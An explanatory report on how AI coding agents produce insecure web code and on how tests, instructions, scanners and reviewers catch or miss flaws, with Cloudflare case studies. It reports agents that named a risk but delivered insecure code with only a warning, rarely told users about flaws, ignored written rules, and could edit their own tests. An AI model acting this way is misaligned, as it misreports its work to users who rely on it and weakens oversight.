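There is some evidence that training a model to write tests makes its code more secure. *SecureVibe* (2026) trained models on examples of agents at work. Examples that simply ended in secure code improved functionality but did not reliably improve security. Examples that also contained explicit planning and test writing raised the share of secure solutions, but because they contained both, it is unclear which one helped.

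A team can reduce the risk by having a person, or an agent that hasn't seen the code, write the refusal tests from the access rules, and by running those tests on a server where the coding agent can't edit them.

### What a slow suite costs

Suppose an agent edits the code and runs the tests 20 times. The test runs take a little over 3 minutes in total if the suite takes 10 seconds, and 3 hours and 20 minutes if it takes 10 minutes. Test speed matters more as models get faster. Fable 5.2 finished its SusVibes tasks in a median of 1.9 minutes, so a single run of the 10-minute suite would take about five times as long as all its other work.

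The agent or its user can save time by running the tests less often. But if the agent runs them only after ten edits, a failure could come from any of the ten, and later code may already depend on the faulty one. They can also run only some of the tests. If the agent changes the login middleware while working on the job page and then runs only that page's tests, it won't find out that the invoice page now opens without a login. If they leave the full suite until the end, the agent may have little time or context left for repairs. Many harnesses also stop commands that run for too long, so a slow suite may never finish.

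How often agents respond in these ways is less clear, because most of the available measurements concern a different problem, repeated test runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran the same group of tests 22 times without changing the code in between, until it reached its step limit. Those runs would take less than 4 minutes with a 10-second suite, and 3 hours and 40 minutes with a 10-minute suite. Claude Code needed nine attempts to run one set of Django tests because it kept using a command that couldn't find them. Including the correct command in the project's instructions would have prevented this.

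Agents also sometimes give up before their code passes a working test. Guo and colleagues let DeepSeek V4 Pro run BackendForge's hidden tests while it worked, but told it only whether the application passed and, if not, which stage failed. The number of tasks it solved rose from two to seven out of 56. In one of the unsolved tasks, it submitted the application after nine failed checks, although it could have continued. A specific message, such as "customer 2 received job 42", would have given it something to fix.

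### Faster compilers and type checkers

Type checking can cause the same delays in large projects. In March 2025, Microsoft announced that it was rewriting the TypeScript compiler in Go. The new compiler runs as native machine code instead of JavaScript and can use several processor cores at once. Microsoft reported that checking the VS Code editor, which has about 1.5 million lines of code, took 7.5 seconds instead of 77.8. That saves more than 23 minutes over 20 checks. For Python, the type checkers Pyrefly and ty, both written in Rust, are also designed to be fast enough to run after every edit.

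Programmers who work with agents tend to recommend such tools. In June 2025, Armin Ronacher advised that an agent's tools should respond quickly and print little unnecessary text. He also praised Go for storing test results and rerunning only the tests that a change could affect, so the agent doesn't have to choose which tests to run. This is advice from one experienced programmer rather than a measured result.

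The better evidence is about whether models finish tasks. Pyrefly's developers found that models did best when the harness checked types after every edit, which is impractical with a slow checker. But neither they nor Microsoft measured vulnerabilities, and there seems to be no experiment in which researchers vary only the speed of the checks and then attack the finished applications.

Faster checks help only if they cover the mistake. The repair company's original suite passes with mistake B however often the agent runs it, and a type checker that accepts the job page in 78 seconds will also accept it in 8. If the project has a refusal test, or a `findJob` function that requires a `LoggedInCustomer`, a fast check can report the missing owner while the agent is still working on that page. A few dozen requests to a local server usually take only seconds, so a team with a 10-minute suite could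 run the refusal tests after every edit and leave the slow browser tests until the end.

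## Do existing code and written instructions steer an agent toward secure code?

Tests find a mistake after an agent has made it. The code an agent writes in the first place depends partly on the project's existing code and on the instructions people give the agent, either in the request or in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session.

The makers of Rails consider existing patterns an advantage. Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI* argues that standard names and folders show an agent where a change belongs, that short code leaves more room in its context, and that models have learned the usual patterns from decades of public Rails code. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created Rails, adds that people can review the result quickly because it has little boilerplate.

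Ruby on Rails also publishes a benchmark, but it compares models on Rails tasks, not Rails with other frameworks, so it can't show whether the conventions help. Rails doesn't claim on the page that the conventions make code more secure, but the argument could extend to security. If every handler in a project begins with `current_user.jobs`, an agent that imitates them includes the ownership check without having to think of it. Imitating handlers that begin with `Job.find` produces mistake B, the page that shows customers each other's jobs.

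### Copying from neighbouring applications

In November 2026, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested how nearby secure and insecure code affects the code agents write. Their web experiment had 96 tasks, with 24 scenarios in each of four frameworks. In each task, an agent wrote a new application in its own folder of a larger project. The project contained either no other applications or up to five finished ones in the same framework. The new application didn't depend on the others, and the prompt didn't mention them.

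The researchers made two versions of every neighbour from a working application and small patches, each of which fixed one type of weakness. The secure version had all the patches and the insecure version had none, and both passed the same functional tests. Each neighbour shared at least one possible weakness with the new application, for example because both stored passwords.

Every agent did every task three times. A result counted only if the application worked and withstood all the attacks. The table shows how the share of such results changed, in percentage points, compared with the same tasks without neighbours:

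| Agent | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Each score comes from 288 applications, so a change of three or four points for a single agent could easily be chance. The average gap of 7.8 points is less likely to be chance, especially since all three agents moved in the same direction. In a further test, the prompt asked the agents to follow the existing style, and five neighbours had a larger effect than one.

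Agents seem to copy particular solutions rather than a general level of care. When the neighbours' only weaknesses were ones that couldn't occur in the new application, their security made little difference. The weaknesses that increased most were badly protected passwords and other credentials, access to files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting. Faulty permission checks were one of the seven types tested but not one of these three, so the experiment is weaker evidence that agents copy mistake B.

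### Code that the agent has to read

The effect was much larger in the second experiment, which used five established C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. In these languages, the programmer usually has to check that data fits in the memory reserved for it. A missing check can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it.

Sun and colleagues chose 20 places where people had fixed such a mistake. They cut out each repaired passage and asked an agent to write it again from a short description of what the code should do, without mentioning the danger. Each project also contained similar code elsewhere, which was mostly secure in one version of the task and mostly insecure in the other. They then built the project and gave it an input known to crash the vulnerable version.

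One task came from OpenSC, which lets computers use smart cards. The agent had to construct a file's address on the card by adding two bytes to the address of the folder above it. A function in another file did the same job, but it checked that there was enough room in only one of the task's two versions. GPT-5.6 Sol read that function in both versions and included the check only when the function had one.

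Across five agents, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91 to 42 percent.

The 35.4 figure is best compared with the 7.8-point gap in the web experiment, since both compare secure surroundings with insecure ones. The 3.4-point drop is relative to having no neighbours, a condition the C and C++ tasks lack because the missing passage needs the code around it. Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between 35.4 and 7.8 to this same dependence on surrounding code. An agent can write a separate web application without opening the other folders, but to fill a gap in OpenSC it has to study how the rest of the program works.

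The selection of tasks probably contributed too, because the researchers picked C and C++ passages that had a close match elsewhere in the project, so the agent always had something to copy. The scoring also differed. A web application fails if any attack succeeds, so copying a vulnerability into an application that already has one doesn't lower the score further.

Everyday work on a web application is often closer to the C and C++ tasks, because new pages have to fit in with existing ones. Suppose the repair company asks for an invoice page. The agent will probably open the job page to see how the project checks logins and queries the database:

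```ts
// Already in the project, with mistake B
app.get('/jobs/:id', requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  res.json(await db.query(
    "SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE id = $1", [req.params.id]));
});

// New, in the same style
app.get('/invoices/:id', requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  res.json(await db.query(
    "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = $1", [req.params.id]));
});
```

The new page follows the project's existing pattern, so it exposes every invoice, and the next agent finds two examples of that pattern to copy. Sun and colleagues worry about this cycle, but they measured only one step of it and didn't test new routes in an existing web application. Secure examples aren't sufficient to prevent mistakes. In the audit of live applications, some agents added a route without the protection that all the existing routes had.

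### Telling the agent how to treat existing code

A team could try to prevent such copying with an instruction. Sun and colleagues tested three, each a sentence or two long. The first told the agent to follow the project's structure and code style. The second told it to be careful with existing code and not to copy its bugs. The third was BaxBench's general security reminder, which doesn't mention existing code.

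Asking agents to follow the existing style made the surrounding code affect them more. In the web experiment, secure neighbouring code helped more and insecure neighbouring code did more harm. GLM 5.3's loss next to insecure code doubled from 4.5 to 9 points. In C and C++, the gap between results in secure and insecure surroundings widened for every agent, to between 39 and 55 points. Putting "Follow our conventions" in a project's instructions is therefore risky if nobody has checked whether those conventions are secure.

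With the warning against copying bugs, Opus 5 did as well next to insecure web applications as it had with no neighbours. GLM 5.3 recovered only part of its loss, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't improve. The warned agents also gained less from secure neighbours than when they were following the existing style. They apparently relied less on all existing code, rather than picking out the good parts.

The security reminder improved results whether the surrounding code was secure or insecure, but the surrounding code still made a difference. With the reminder, all of GPT-5.6 Sol's C and C++ results were secure when the similar code was secure, compared with 68 percent when it was insecure. Across the five agents, gaps of 11 to 32 percentage points between the secure and insecure conditions remained with either the warning or the reminder.

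The agents usually had the knowledge to do better. For three of them, the researchers continued the conversations that had produced C and C++ code with the flaw, and asked whether the new code had any bugs. The agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. When asked in a separate copy of the conversation why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5 percent of cases that they had followed another part of the project, which had a similar flaw. This explanation agrees with the experiment, though models' explanations of their own behaviour aren't always reliable.

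The agents rarely warned the user about the flaw unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8 percent of its vulnerable results and Opus 5 in 5.9 percent, while the other three agents never did.

### Replaying 70 real mistakes

If agents can recognise most of these flaws when asked, telling them to review their work might be an easy remedy. Deng and colleagues tested this and other changes on 70 of the vulnerabilities from their audit. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the vulnerability appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw had come back.

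The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model at the time, with a short request in the words of a non-expert. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. The agent attempted each task three times per configuration, which makes 1,680 runs in total and 210 for each row of this table:

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Request says the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
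| Agent has a security skill | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |

A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. The developer Addy Osmani wrote one that covers security.

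The words "ready for production" more than halved the rate, even though they don't name any specific weakness. They helped most with rules that the user hadn't stated, such as checking permissions on the server, where the rate fell from 24.2 to 6.1 percent. This is probably because they change what counts as finished. An agent that thinks it is building a demo can reasonably skip the password check that a real service needs.

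The production request and the skill each also helped when the original agent had fixed an error by weakening a control. The flaw returned in 48.1 percent of those runs at baseline and 25.9 percent with either change. The skill made no difference to unfinished tasks that somebody had marked for later, such as the login page that never checked a password. Its instructions may do little for a job the agent has already decided to postpone.

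The request to review changes lowered the rate by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. Agents found 69.9 percent of flaws when Sun and colleagues asked about bugs, but the two results are not directly comparable. A missing memory check is clearly a bug, because the program crashes. A job page without an ownership check does everything the user requested, so an agent that compares its code with the request finds nothing wrong. For flaws that broke an unstated rule, the rate was 24.2 percent with or without the review. Sun and colleagues also asked a separate question after the work was done, and they measured whether agents recognised the flaw, not whether they repaired it.

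The detailed technical request did the most harm. All the requests asked for the same feature without revealing which flaw the researchers were looking for. From the records of the runs, Deng and colleagues concluded that technical detail made the agent follow the request more literally and use less of its own judgement. At the repair company, a manager might ask for "a page where customers can see their job". A programmer might ask for "a GET route that selects the row from `jobs` by its `id` and returns it as JSON", which describes mistake B almost word for word.

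In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned (20.7 percent), the agent had named the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. It often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the flaw. A user who can't read code may not understand the warning, and a comment doesn't protect anyone once the application is online.

The researchers chose tasks that an agent had already got wrong once, so the 25.7 percent isn't a rate for ordinary work. They looked only for the original flaw, so they would have missed any others a run introduced. They also don't report how many runs produced a working feature, and an agent can avoid some vulnerabilities by leaving part of the feature out.

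### Listing the requirements

A more direct approach is to write down what secure code has to do. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Code with Opus 4.8 build six small applications in Flask, FastAPI and Express, twice each. The two prompts for each application were identical, except that the second ended with a section of general security requirements, which was the same for all six. The requirements included, for example, checking on every request whether the user may access the item, keeping secrets out of the code and using placeholders in database queries.

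Andročec then examined the applications with scanners and by hand, and confirmed 51 findings in those built without the extra section and 24 in those built with it. The count fell in all six pairs, which would happen by chance at most 1 time in 64 if the section had no effect. Serious findings fell even more, from two critical and 11 high-severity to none.

Both critical findings came from secrets written into the code. In a task-management application, anyone who knew the secret could create a valid login token for any user, and in an admin dashboard they could forge an administrator's session. The 24 remaining findings were mostly minor configuration issues. Some came from the container setup, which was the same for both versions.

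The agent built each version only once, and Andročec rated all the findings alone. The applications and the list of requirements also both came from the OWASP Top 10, so the study shows what effect a list can have when it covers the mistakes that someone later looks for.

Most users couldn't write such a list, but Farinha's tool supplies one. It matches words in the task to a catalogue of security requirements and returns those that seem to apply. On DualGauge, a benchmark of short Python tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed all the security tests on 44.1 percent of 59 tasks without the tool and 78 percent with it. A language model judged whether the code passed.

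The tool's effect on BaxBench's 28 FastAPI applications, where real attacks decide the result, was more complicated. These runs used Claude Opus 4.5:

| | Without the requirements | With the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that work | 26 | 21 |
| Work and withstand the attacks | 17 | 18 |
| Secure share of working applications | 65% | 86% |

The working applications were more secure, but there were fewer of them, so the number that were both working and secure rose by only one. In DualGauge, the number of programs that passed all the functional tests also fell, from 25 to 20. The number that passed both the functional and security tests rose from 12 to 18, but that increase could be due to chance.

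Six FastAPI applications that worked without the requirements failed with them. Four were stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one would not start because the benchmark had given it a secret of only 11 characters, and another rejected a login request that contained an extra field. Real customers might welcome the first check, but the second could lock them out if the company's login page sends that field. The other two had ordinary errors. One rejected every valid input, and the other relied on a library that wasn't installed.

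The requirements also produced some of the untested protections that all 28 applications had lacked without them. Sixteen applications now had code to limit requests or resources, 21 had code to turn off the public description of the routes, and five had code to lock accounts after failed logins. Farinha searched for this code but didn't test whether it works.

A list of requirements doesn't help with flaws it leaves out. For one task, the tool returned 41 requirements, but none covered search patterns that an attacker can make extremely slow to run, and the application remained open to that attack. Farinha also wrote the catalogue, and no outside experts have reviewed it.

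### Searching for a better prompt

Even naming the right weakness doesn't ensure that the model avoids it. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 harmless Python tasks, with prompts that asked for secure production code and named the weakness to avoid. The scanner Semgrep still found a vulnerability in 23 percent of the answers on average. The tasks came from a collection designed to provoke such weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

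The team then automated the search for better instructions. First, a model wrote ordinary-looking programming tasks based on entries in the CWE catalogue, and the researchers kept those that led to vulnerable code. Next, another model rephrased each task again and again to produce a larger and more varied collection. To keep the collection difficult, the software accepted a new version with this probability:

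```text
min(1, failure rate of the new version / failure rate of the old version)
```

Suppose a task leads to vulnerable code in 60 percent of attempts. A new version that leads to vulnerable code in 70 percent always replaces it, while one that does so in 30 percent replaces it half the time. Each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next, so the wording gradually moves away from the original. This process produced 80,000 prompts.

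Finally, the software improved the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. It tested a version of the prompt on tasks from the collection, then gave the resulting code and Semgrep's warnings to another model, which rewrote the prompt. After many rounds, it kept the version that worked best.

On new tasks, the improved prompts reduced the vulnerability rate by up to 48 percent, and about as many answers passed their functional tests. The prompts also helped on 203 requests based on developers' real conversations with coding agents. Einstein and colleagues put the cost at about $150 per model, although the token price and count they give work out to $750, but either amount is small for a company that sells a coding agent.

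The experiment's main weakness is that Semgrep both guided the search and scored the result. Some of the improvement may come from code that avoids the patterns Semgrep detects without being any safer. Such a scanner also can't determine who may read job 42, so the search had no signal favouring instructions about ownership. The models wrote only Python, and they wrote each program in a single reply, without an existing project around it.

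### What a written rule can guarantee

Instructions can make a mistake less likely, but the risk still adds up over many tasks. Over ten independent tasks like those that Deng and colleagues replayed, the chance that at least one flaw returns is 95 percent at baseline and 69 percent with the instruction "ready for production". The outcome of a single task is also hard to predict, since three identical attempts gave different results in 22 percent of the combinations of task and configuration.

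A general reminder may also fail to override a bad instruction, such as the audit's example of being told to hide a key with a Caesar cipher. Four of the replayed flaws came from insecure instructions. These flaws returned in one of 12 runs at baseline and in three of 12 with the production request. That is too few runs to show that the request made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

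Many teams put their rules for agents in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` so that they don't have to repeat them. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of such files with 6,541 commits by agents, using automatically generated scripts to check each rule. On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8 percent of the commits where it applied. They followed more than half of the rules every time they applied, but never followed many of the others.

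Only 71.3 percent of the scripts that Voria and colleagues inspected tested the rule correctly. Of 8,726 clear and practical instructions, just 118 (1.4 percent) concerned security, and the researchers could check only 18 of those against a commit. Some rules, such as an instruction to run the security tests before finishing, leave no trace in the finished code.

Automatically checking an agent's work against written rules is more effective than giving it the rules as text alone. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converts instruction files into automatic checks, some of which inspect the code while others block forbidden commands before they run. In 300 tasks from open-source Python projects, GPT-5.2 received the rules as text, and 67 percent of its final changes broke none of them. The share rose to 88.3 percent when the software also reported violations and let the agent correct them. When another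 language model acted as the critic instead, the share was 50.3 percent.

Those rules covered style, commands and project structure, not security, and Sharma measured success with the same checks that had guided the agent. Even by those checks, about one change in nine broke a rule, because the software gave the agent at most five rounds of feedback and then accepted its change even if it failed. For such a check to enforce a rule, a team has to reject any change that fails it.

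The repair company could write "customers may read only their own jobs" in its instruction file and also keep the test in which customer 2 requests customer 1's job. The instruction makes a correct first draft more likely, and it also applies to pages that have no test, including ones nobody has thought of yet. If the agent ignores it on the job page, the test fails and the company's server can refuse the change. On a new invoice page without a test, the company relies only on the instruction and whatever code the agent copies from a neighboring page.

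## Why do scanners and reviewers miss these mistakes?

Even if the new invoice page has no test, the repair company can have a static scanner, an engineer or another AI model check its code before it goes live. All of them catch some mistakes, but they can miss this one because it is a missing condition rather than a bad line of code.

### How a scanner follows input

The simplest scanner rules look for a risky function, such as `eval`, wherever it appears. Other rules trace how data moves through the program, a method called taint analysis. GitHub's scanner CodeQL can do this. As Morkonda and colleagues explain, it converts the source code into a database that records, among other things, how data flows through the program. It then runs queries on the database, each aimed at one kind of weakness. A typical query describes:

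- sources, where outsiders' data enters the program, such as `req.query`
- sinks, where that data could do harm, such as a function that runs SQL
- sanitizers, which make the data harmless on the way, for example by converting it to a number

The scanner reports any path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a sanitizer. Mistake A, the search page that returns every customer's jobs, contains such a path:

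```ts
const text = req.query.text as string;    // Source: a visitor wrote this
const jobs = await db.query(              // Sink: runs its first argument as SQL
  "SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE customer_id = " + req.user.id +
  " AND title LIKE '%" + text + "%'");    // The visitor's text joins the query
```

The safe version passes the text in the second argument, as the value of a placeholder. That argument isn't a sink, so the scanner reports nothing.

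Tracing works only if the scanner supports the libraries involved. Morkonda and colleagues give an example where it worked. Gemini wrote a page that takes an image name from the URL and opens the file with that name, so a request for `../../etc/passwd` would return a system file. CodeQL reported this flaw. IBM's watsonx used a function that opens files only within the image folder, and CodeQL raised no alert.

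But CodeQL's queries found no instances of six of the 12 weakness types in that study, although the prompts were designed to provoke each type. Three of the six had no query. The six included missing authentication, which is understandable, but also SQL injection, which taint analysis should be good at finding. Many of the prompts asked for a single function, so the code may not have shown where its data came from. The researchers used GPT-4o to search for these six types instead.

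Mistake B, the missing ownership check, is harder for a scanner. Suppose the repair company also has a page that describes each service it offers:

```ts
// Safe: every customer may read about every service
app.get('/services/:id', requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  res.json(await db.query(
    "SELECT * FROM services WHERE id = $1", [req.params.id]));
});

// Unsafe: a job belongs to one customer
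app.get('/jobs/:id', requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  res.json(await db.query(
    "SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE id = $1", [req.params.id]));
});
```

The two handlers are identical except for the names. A scanner would need information that jobs are private and services are not to report only the second. The `customer_id` column in the jobs table suggests that jobs are private, but a table of public reviews would have one too.

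Mistake C, the export outside the administrators' router, does leave a pattern, but only somebody who knows this project can describe it. The scanner Semgrep lets teams write their own rules:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: admin-route-outside-router
    languages: [typescript]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Attach this route to the admin router.
    patterns:
      - pattern: app.get($PATH, ...)
      - metavariable-regex:
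          metavariable: $PATH
          regex: '.*/admin.*'
```

This rule flags `app.get('/admin/export', exportAllJobs)`. It would miss the same handler at `/export` and wrongly flag an admin route that has its own role check.

### What scanners found in AI-written applications

Vero and colleagues compared the commercial scanner Snyk Code with their own attacks on the 237 working BaxBench applications written by OpenAI's o1. The attacks succeeded against about half of the applications, and Snyk missed 64 of those, roughly half of them.

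Snyk also flagged 25 applications that had withstood the attacks. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 16 were false alarms and two concerned limits on the number of requests, which companies often enforce outside the application. The other seven were real vulnerabilities that the attacks had failed to exploit. The comparison may favour Snyk, because the researchers had used its reports on sample applications when they developed their attacks.

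In the FastAPI and Next.js experiment, Ong and Vikati ran Bandit, Semgrep and two tools that look for packages with known flaws on all 12 finished applications. None of the tools reported a problem, even though some of the applications accepted `.exe` uploads. The rule against these uploads was in the prompt, which these tools don't check. They also ran Nuclei, which sends requests to a running application, against the FastAPI versions, but it only identified the server software.

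*Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Turku, compared scanners with manual attacks in more detail. Khan had GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write 75 FastAPI applications in total. Each model made five attempts at each of five tasks: login, user roles, file uploads, payments and messages from outside services.

Bandit and Semgrep flagged 61 of the 75 applications, but 34 percent of their alerts were false. For example, Semgrep flagged database queries that already used placeholders, and Bandit flagged random numbers used only to simulate payments. Of the 107 alerts that Khan confirmed, 90 fell into three groups: passwords or keys in the code (40), servers that accept connections on every network address (33) and overly permissive CORS settings (17).

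The two studies probably got such different results because their prompts differed. Ong and Vikati told the agents to keep secrets out of the code and to allow only one other website under CORS, which ruled out two of the three groups. An application with no alerts may therefore have avoided only the mistakes that scanners are good at finding.

Khan also tested the running applications with Schemathesis, a tool that generates many valid and invalid requests from an application's description of its routes. It produced 161 findings, 70 of which were crashes. It was much less useful for finding permission mistakes. In the user-roles task, only an administrator could create accounts, and the tool had no administrator login, so it never logged in to any of those applications. It ran logged-in scans on just 13 of the 75 applications, all from the login task. To find mistake B, it would have needed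 two accounts and a rule about who owns what.

Finally, Khan read the code of 30 applications and attacked them by hand. For each task, he chose the three applications with the fewest automated findings and the three with the most. He found 45 vulnerabilities in 22 of the 30 applications (73 percent). Because he chose the extremes, this percentage is not an estimate for all 75 applications.

Several of these vulnerabilities had produced no alert. DeepSeek wrote one sign-up form like this, slightly simplified:

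```python
class UserBase(BaseModel):
    username: str
    role: UserRole            # Meant for internal use

class UserCreate(UserBase):   # The sign-up form inherits the role
    password: str
```

Anyone could register with the role `admin` in Infinum's project tracker. Validation accepted the request because the form's definition listed `role` as an allowed field. The safe version would define `role` only in the class the server uses internally.

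GPT-5.2's payment service charged for an order more than once if several payment requests arrived at once, because each request checked whether the order was unpaid before any of them had recorded a payment. Its upload page checked file types, but relied on a header the sender could leave out, so Khan was able to upload a Windows program.

A scanner should have been able to catch one of the missed vulnerabilities. An application written by DeepSeek sent a request to any address that a user supplied, including the address of its own database. That is a direct path from a source to a sink, so the scanners missed it because of flaws in the tools or their rules, not in the method.

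### A reviewed library with a missing check

Someone who knows that jobs are private may still overlook a missing check. In early 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare published an unusually well-documented example, a login library written largely with Claude. In the library's README, Cloudflare says that security experts "thoroughly reviewed" every line and compared it with the relevant standards. The project's lead engineer had started out sceptical of AI and expected to laugh at the code.

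The library implements the server side of OAuth, a standard that lets people give one application access to their data in another. Suppose the repair company lets a calendar application read customers' appointments:

1. The calendar application sends the customer's browser to the repair company's approval page, along with its own ID and a return address.
2. The customer approves the request.
3. The repair company's server sends the browser to the return address with a one-time code.
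4. The calendar application exchanges the code for a token that gives it access to the appointments.

The server must check that the return address is one that the calendar application has registered. Otherwise, an attacker can make a link with the calendar application's ID and the attacker's own return address, and the server will send the code there. The missing check takes only a few lines:

```ts
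if (!client.redirectUris.includes(request.redirectUri)) {
  throw new Error('Unknown return address');
}
```

According to OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-4143, the library checked the address in step 4 but not before step 3, so the attacker already had the code by the time of the check. The attack worked only if the victim had approved the application before and the server approved repeat requests automatically, as many do. The victim then only had to visit a malicious page. The advisory rates the severity as medium (6.0 out of 10), and version 0.0.5 fixed the flaw.

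The reviewers had the knowledge to catch this mistake. The advisory calls the check a "basic, well-known requirement" and says the library's author had thought about it a lot while designing the library, then forgot to make sure it was in the code. The check in step 4 may have made the omission harder to notice, since anyone searching the code for a check of the return address would have found one.

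Review did catch other problems. The project's commit history includes a prompt in which an engineer asks Claude about a "backup" copy of an encryption key. Claude had stored the copy with the data it protected, which defeated the encryption, and the engineer had it removed. Reviewers could see and question that code, whereas the return-address flaw was due to missing code. This difference may explain why review caught one and not the other, but one project can't show that reviewers generally find visible mistakes more easily.

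OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025), published the same day, describes another flaw in the library. OAuth has a safeguard called PKCE. The application creates a secret at the start and must present it to exchange the code, so a stolen code is useless without the secret. An attacker could make the library skip this check.

Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* argues that the design still had fundamental flaws after the review, although Ory considers Cloudflare's reviewers among the best in the industry. Ory attributes this to an ordinary human difficulty. Reviewers have to work to understand generated code in detail, and the code can then change substantially after the next prompt. Ory sells competing software, and nobody has compared this library with one that people wrote and reviewed equally carefully.

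Most projects reveal much less about their reviews. Acceptance rates, such as those for TypeScript changes containing `any`, show how often changes were accepted but not how closely anyone read the code.

A test would have caught the return-address flaw if it had sent an unregistered address to the approval page and expected an error. The rule against accepting unregistered addresses is in a public standard, so an engineer could write this test without reading any of Claude's code.

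### vinext: a framework rebuilt in a week

In February 2026, Cloudflare announced vinext, a replacement for Next.js. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner says he directed Claude to write almost all of it for about $1,100. The project had more than 1,700 unit tests, 380 browser tests, strict automatic checks on every pull request and a type checker. AI agents reviewed the pull requests, and other agents dealt with the review comments. If the tests passed, he merged the change.

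Security companies soon found serious flaws in vinext. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal report that their company's AI scanner, Hacktron, produced 45 findings overnight. They confirmed 24 by hand and labelled four of those critical and seven high severity. However, several share a cause, and the scanner often misjudges severity.

One flaw let visitors avoid a login check in the middleware by disguising the address. In web addresses, `%61` stands for the letter "a" and `%25` for the percent sign, and vinext decoded addresses twice:

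```text
Request              /%2561dmin
Decoded once         /%61dmin     Middleware sees no "/admin" and skips the login check
Decoded twice        /admin       The router serves the administrator's page
```

Pedhapati and Jaiswal point out that the code at each stage was correct on its own. The flaw existed only because the stages treated the address differently, so an agent or person reviewing a change to one stage could easily have approved it.

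Another flaw could give one visitor somebody else's session. On Cloudflare's servers, vinext kept the current request's details in storage that all requests shared, so if the server was handling two requests at once, the second could overwrite the first one's details. The tests passed because they sent one request at a time. vinext could also store a private response and send it to other users, because it identified stored responses by address, method and content but not by which user sent the request. Next.js avoids this with an undocumented rule.

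Sanglé-Ferrière (2026), in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass*, describes a simpler flaw. Next.js 16 lets programmers put their login check in a function named `proxy`. In production, one part of vinext looked only for the older names:

```js
const loginCheck = file.default || file.middleware;   // Ignores file.proxy
```

If a project used the new name, vinext found no login check and served the pages without one. The check worked in development, so a programmer who tried it would have seen the login page. Next.js has tests for files that lack a function it recognises, but nobody had copied them to vinext. The team had gone through the features one by one, and middleware already had other tests.

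vinext's own instructions for agents acknowledge this problem. A write-up listed by CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, quotes them as saying that the project had "repeatedly shipped fixes that diverged from Next.js" because nobody had searched the original tests first.

Next.js's developers recommend repeating the login check in each handler. Doing so would have protected an application against the disguised address and the ignored `proxy` function, but not reliably against the mixed-up sessions, because the handler's check could have read an administrator's session instead of the visitor's.

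Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* reports that Cloudflare's chief technology officer said the agents had repeated vulnerabilities from Next.js's past. He thought asking them to review every published Next.js vulnerability would have helped a lot. Such a review would cover only known flaws, though, and some of the missing protections were unwritten rules or tests.

Nearly all these critics had a commercial interest in the outcome. Sanglé-Ferrière's company, cubic, sells AI code review, and Hacktron sells security scans. Vercel makes Next.js, and its chief executive, who posts as @rauchg, announced seven vulnerabilities in vinext, two of them critical. But the code is public, and Cloudflare fixed the reported problems. The company had also called vinext experimental and advised caution, though a US government site was already using it.

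Such flaws still turn up in Next.js too, after years of human work. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) lists newly disclosed vulnerabilities in React and Next.js, including middleware bypasses, cross-site scripting and cache poisoning.

### When the reviewer is a model

Unlike a scanner, a language model can often guess that jobs are private. In the audit of 200 live applications, AI auditors found missing permission checks, but 44 percent of their distinct, relevant reports failed later verification.

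AI review didn't keep the flaws out of vinext, but AI scans found them soon afterwards. The scans had a different task and more time. Hacktron searched for attacks using a description of the areas most at risk, and cubic ran thousands of agents on the code for 24 hours. Faulkner doesn't say what his reviewing agents were told to look for. An agent checking a change against its stated purpose may approve a router that decodes an address correctly, while one trying to reach `/admin` without a login has a reason to examine the middleware and the router together.

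Pedhapati and Jaiswal argue that such a search needs more computing than writing the code did, because a feature has a limited set of requirements but an attacker can try almost anything. They don't give the price of their scan. They also say that deciding which findings matter was harder than producing them, and that people usually still have to make that decision.

Routine AI review is cheap by comparison. In Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the company says its engineers often waited hours for a first human review. It now runs an AI reviewer on proposed changes. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) explains the process:

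1. A coordinating agent starts up to seven specialists, including one for security.
2. Each specialist has narrow instructions, with a list of things it should not report, and rates its findings as critical, warnings or suggestions.
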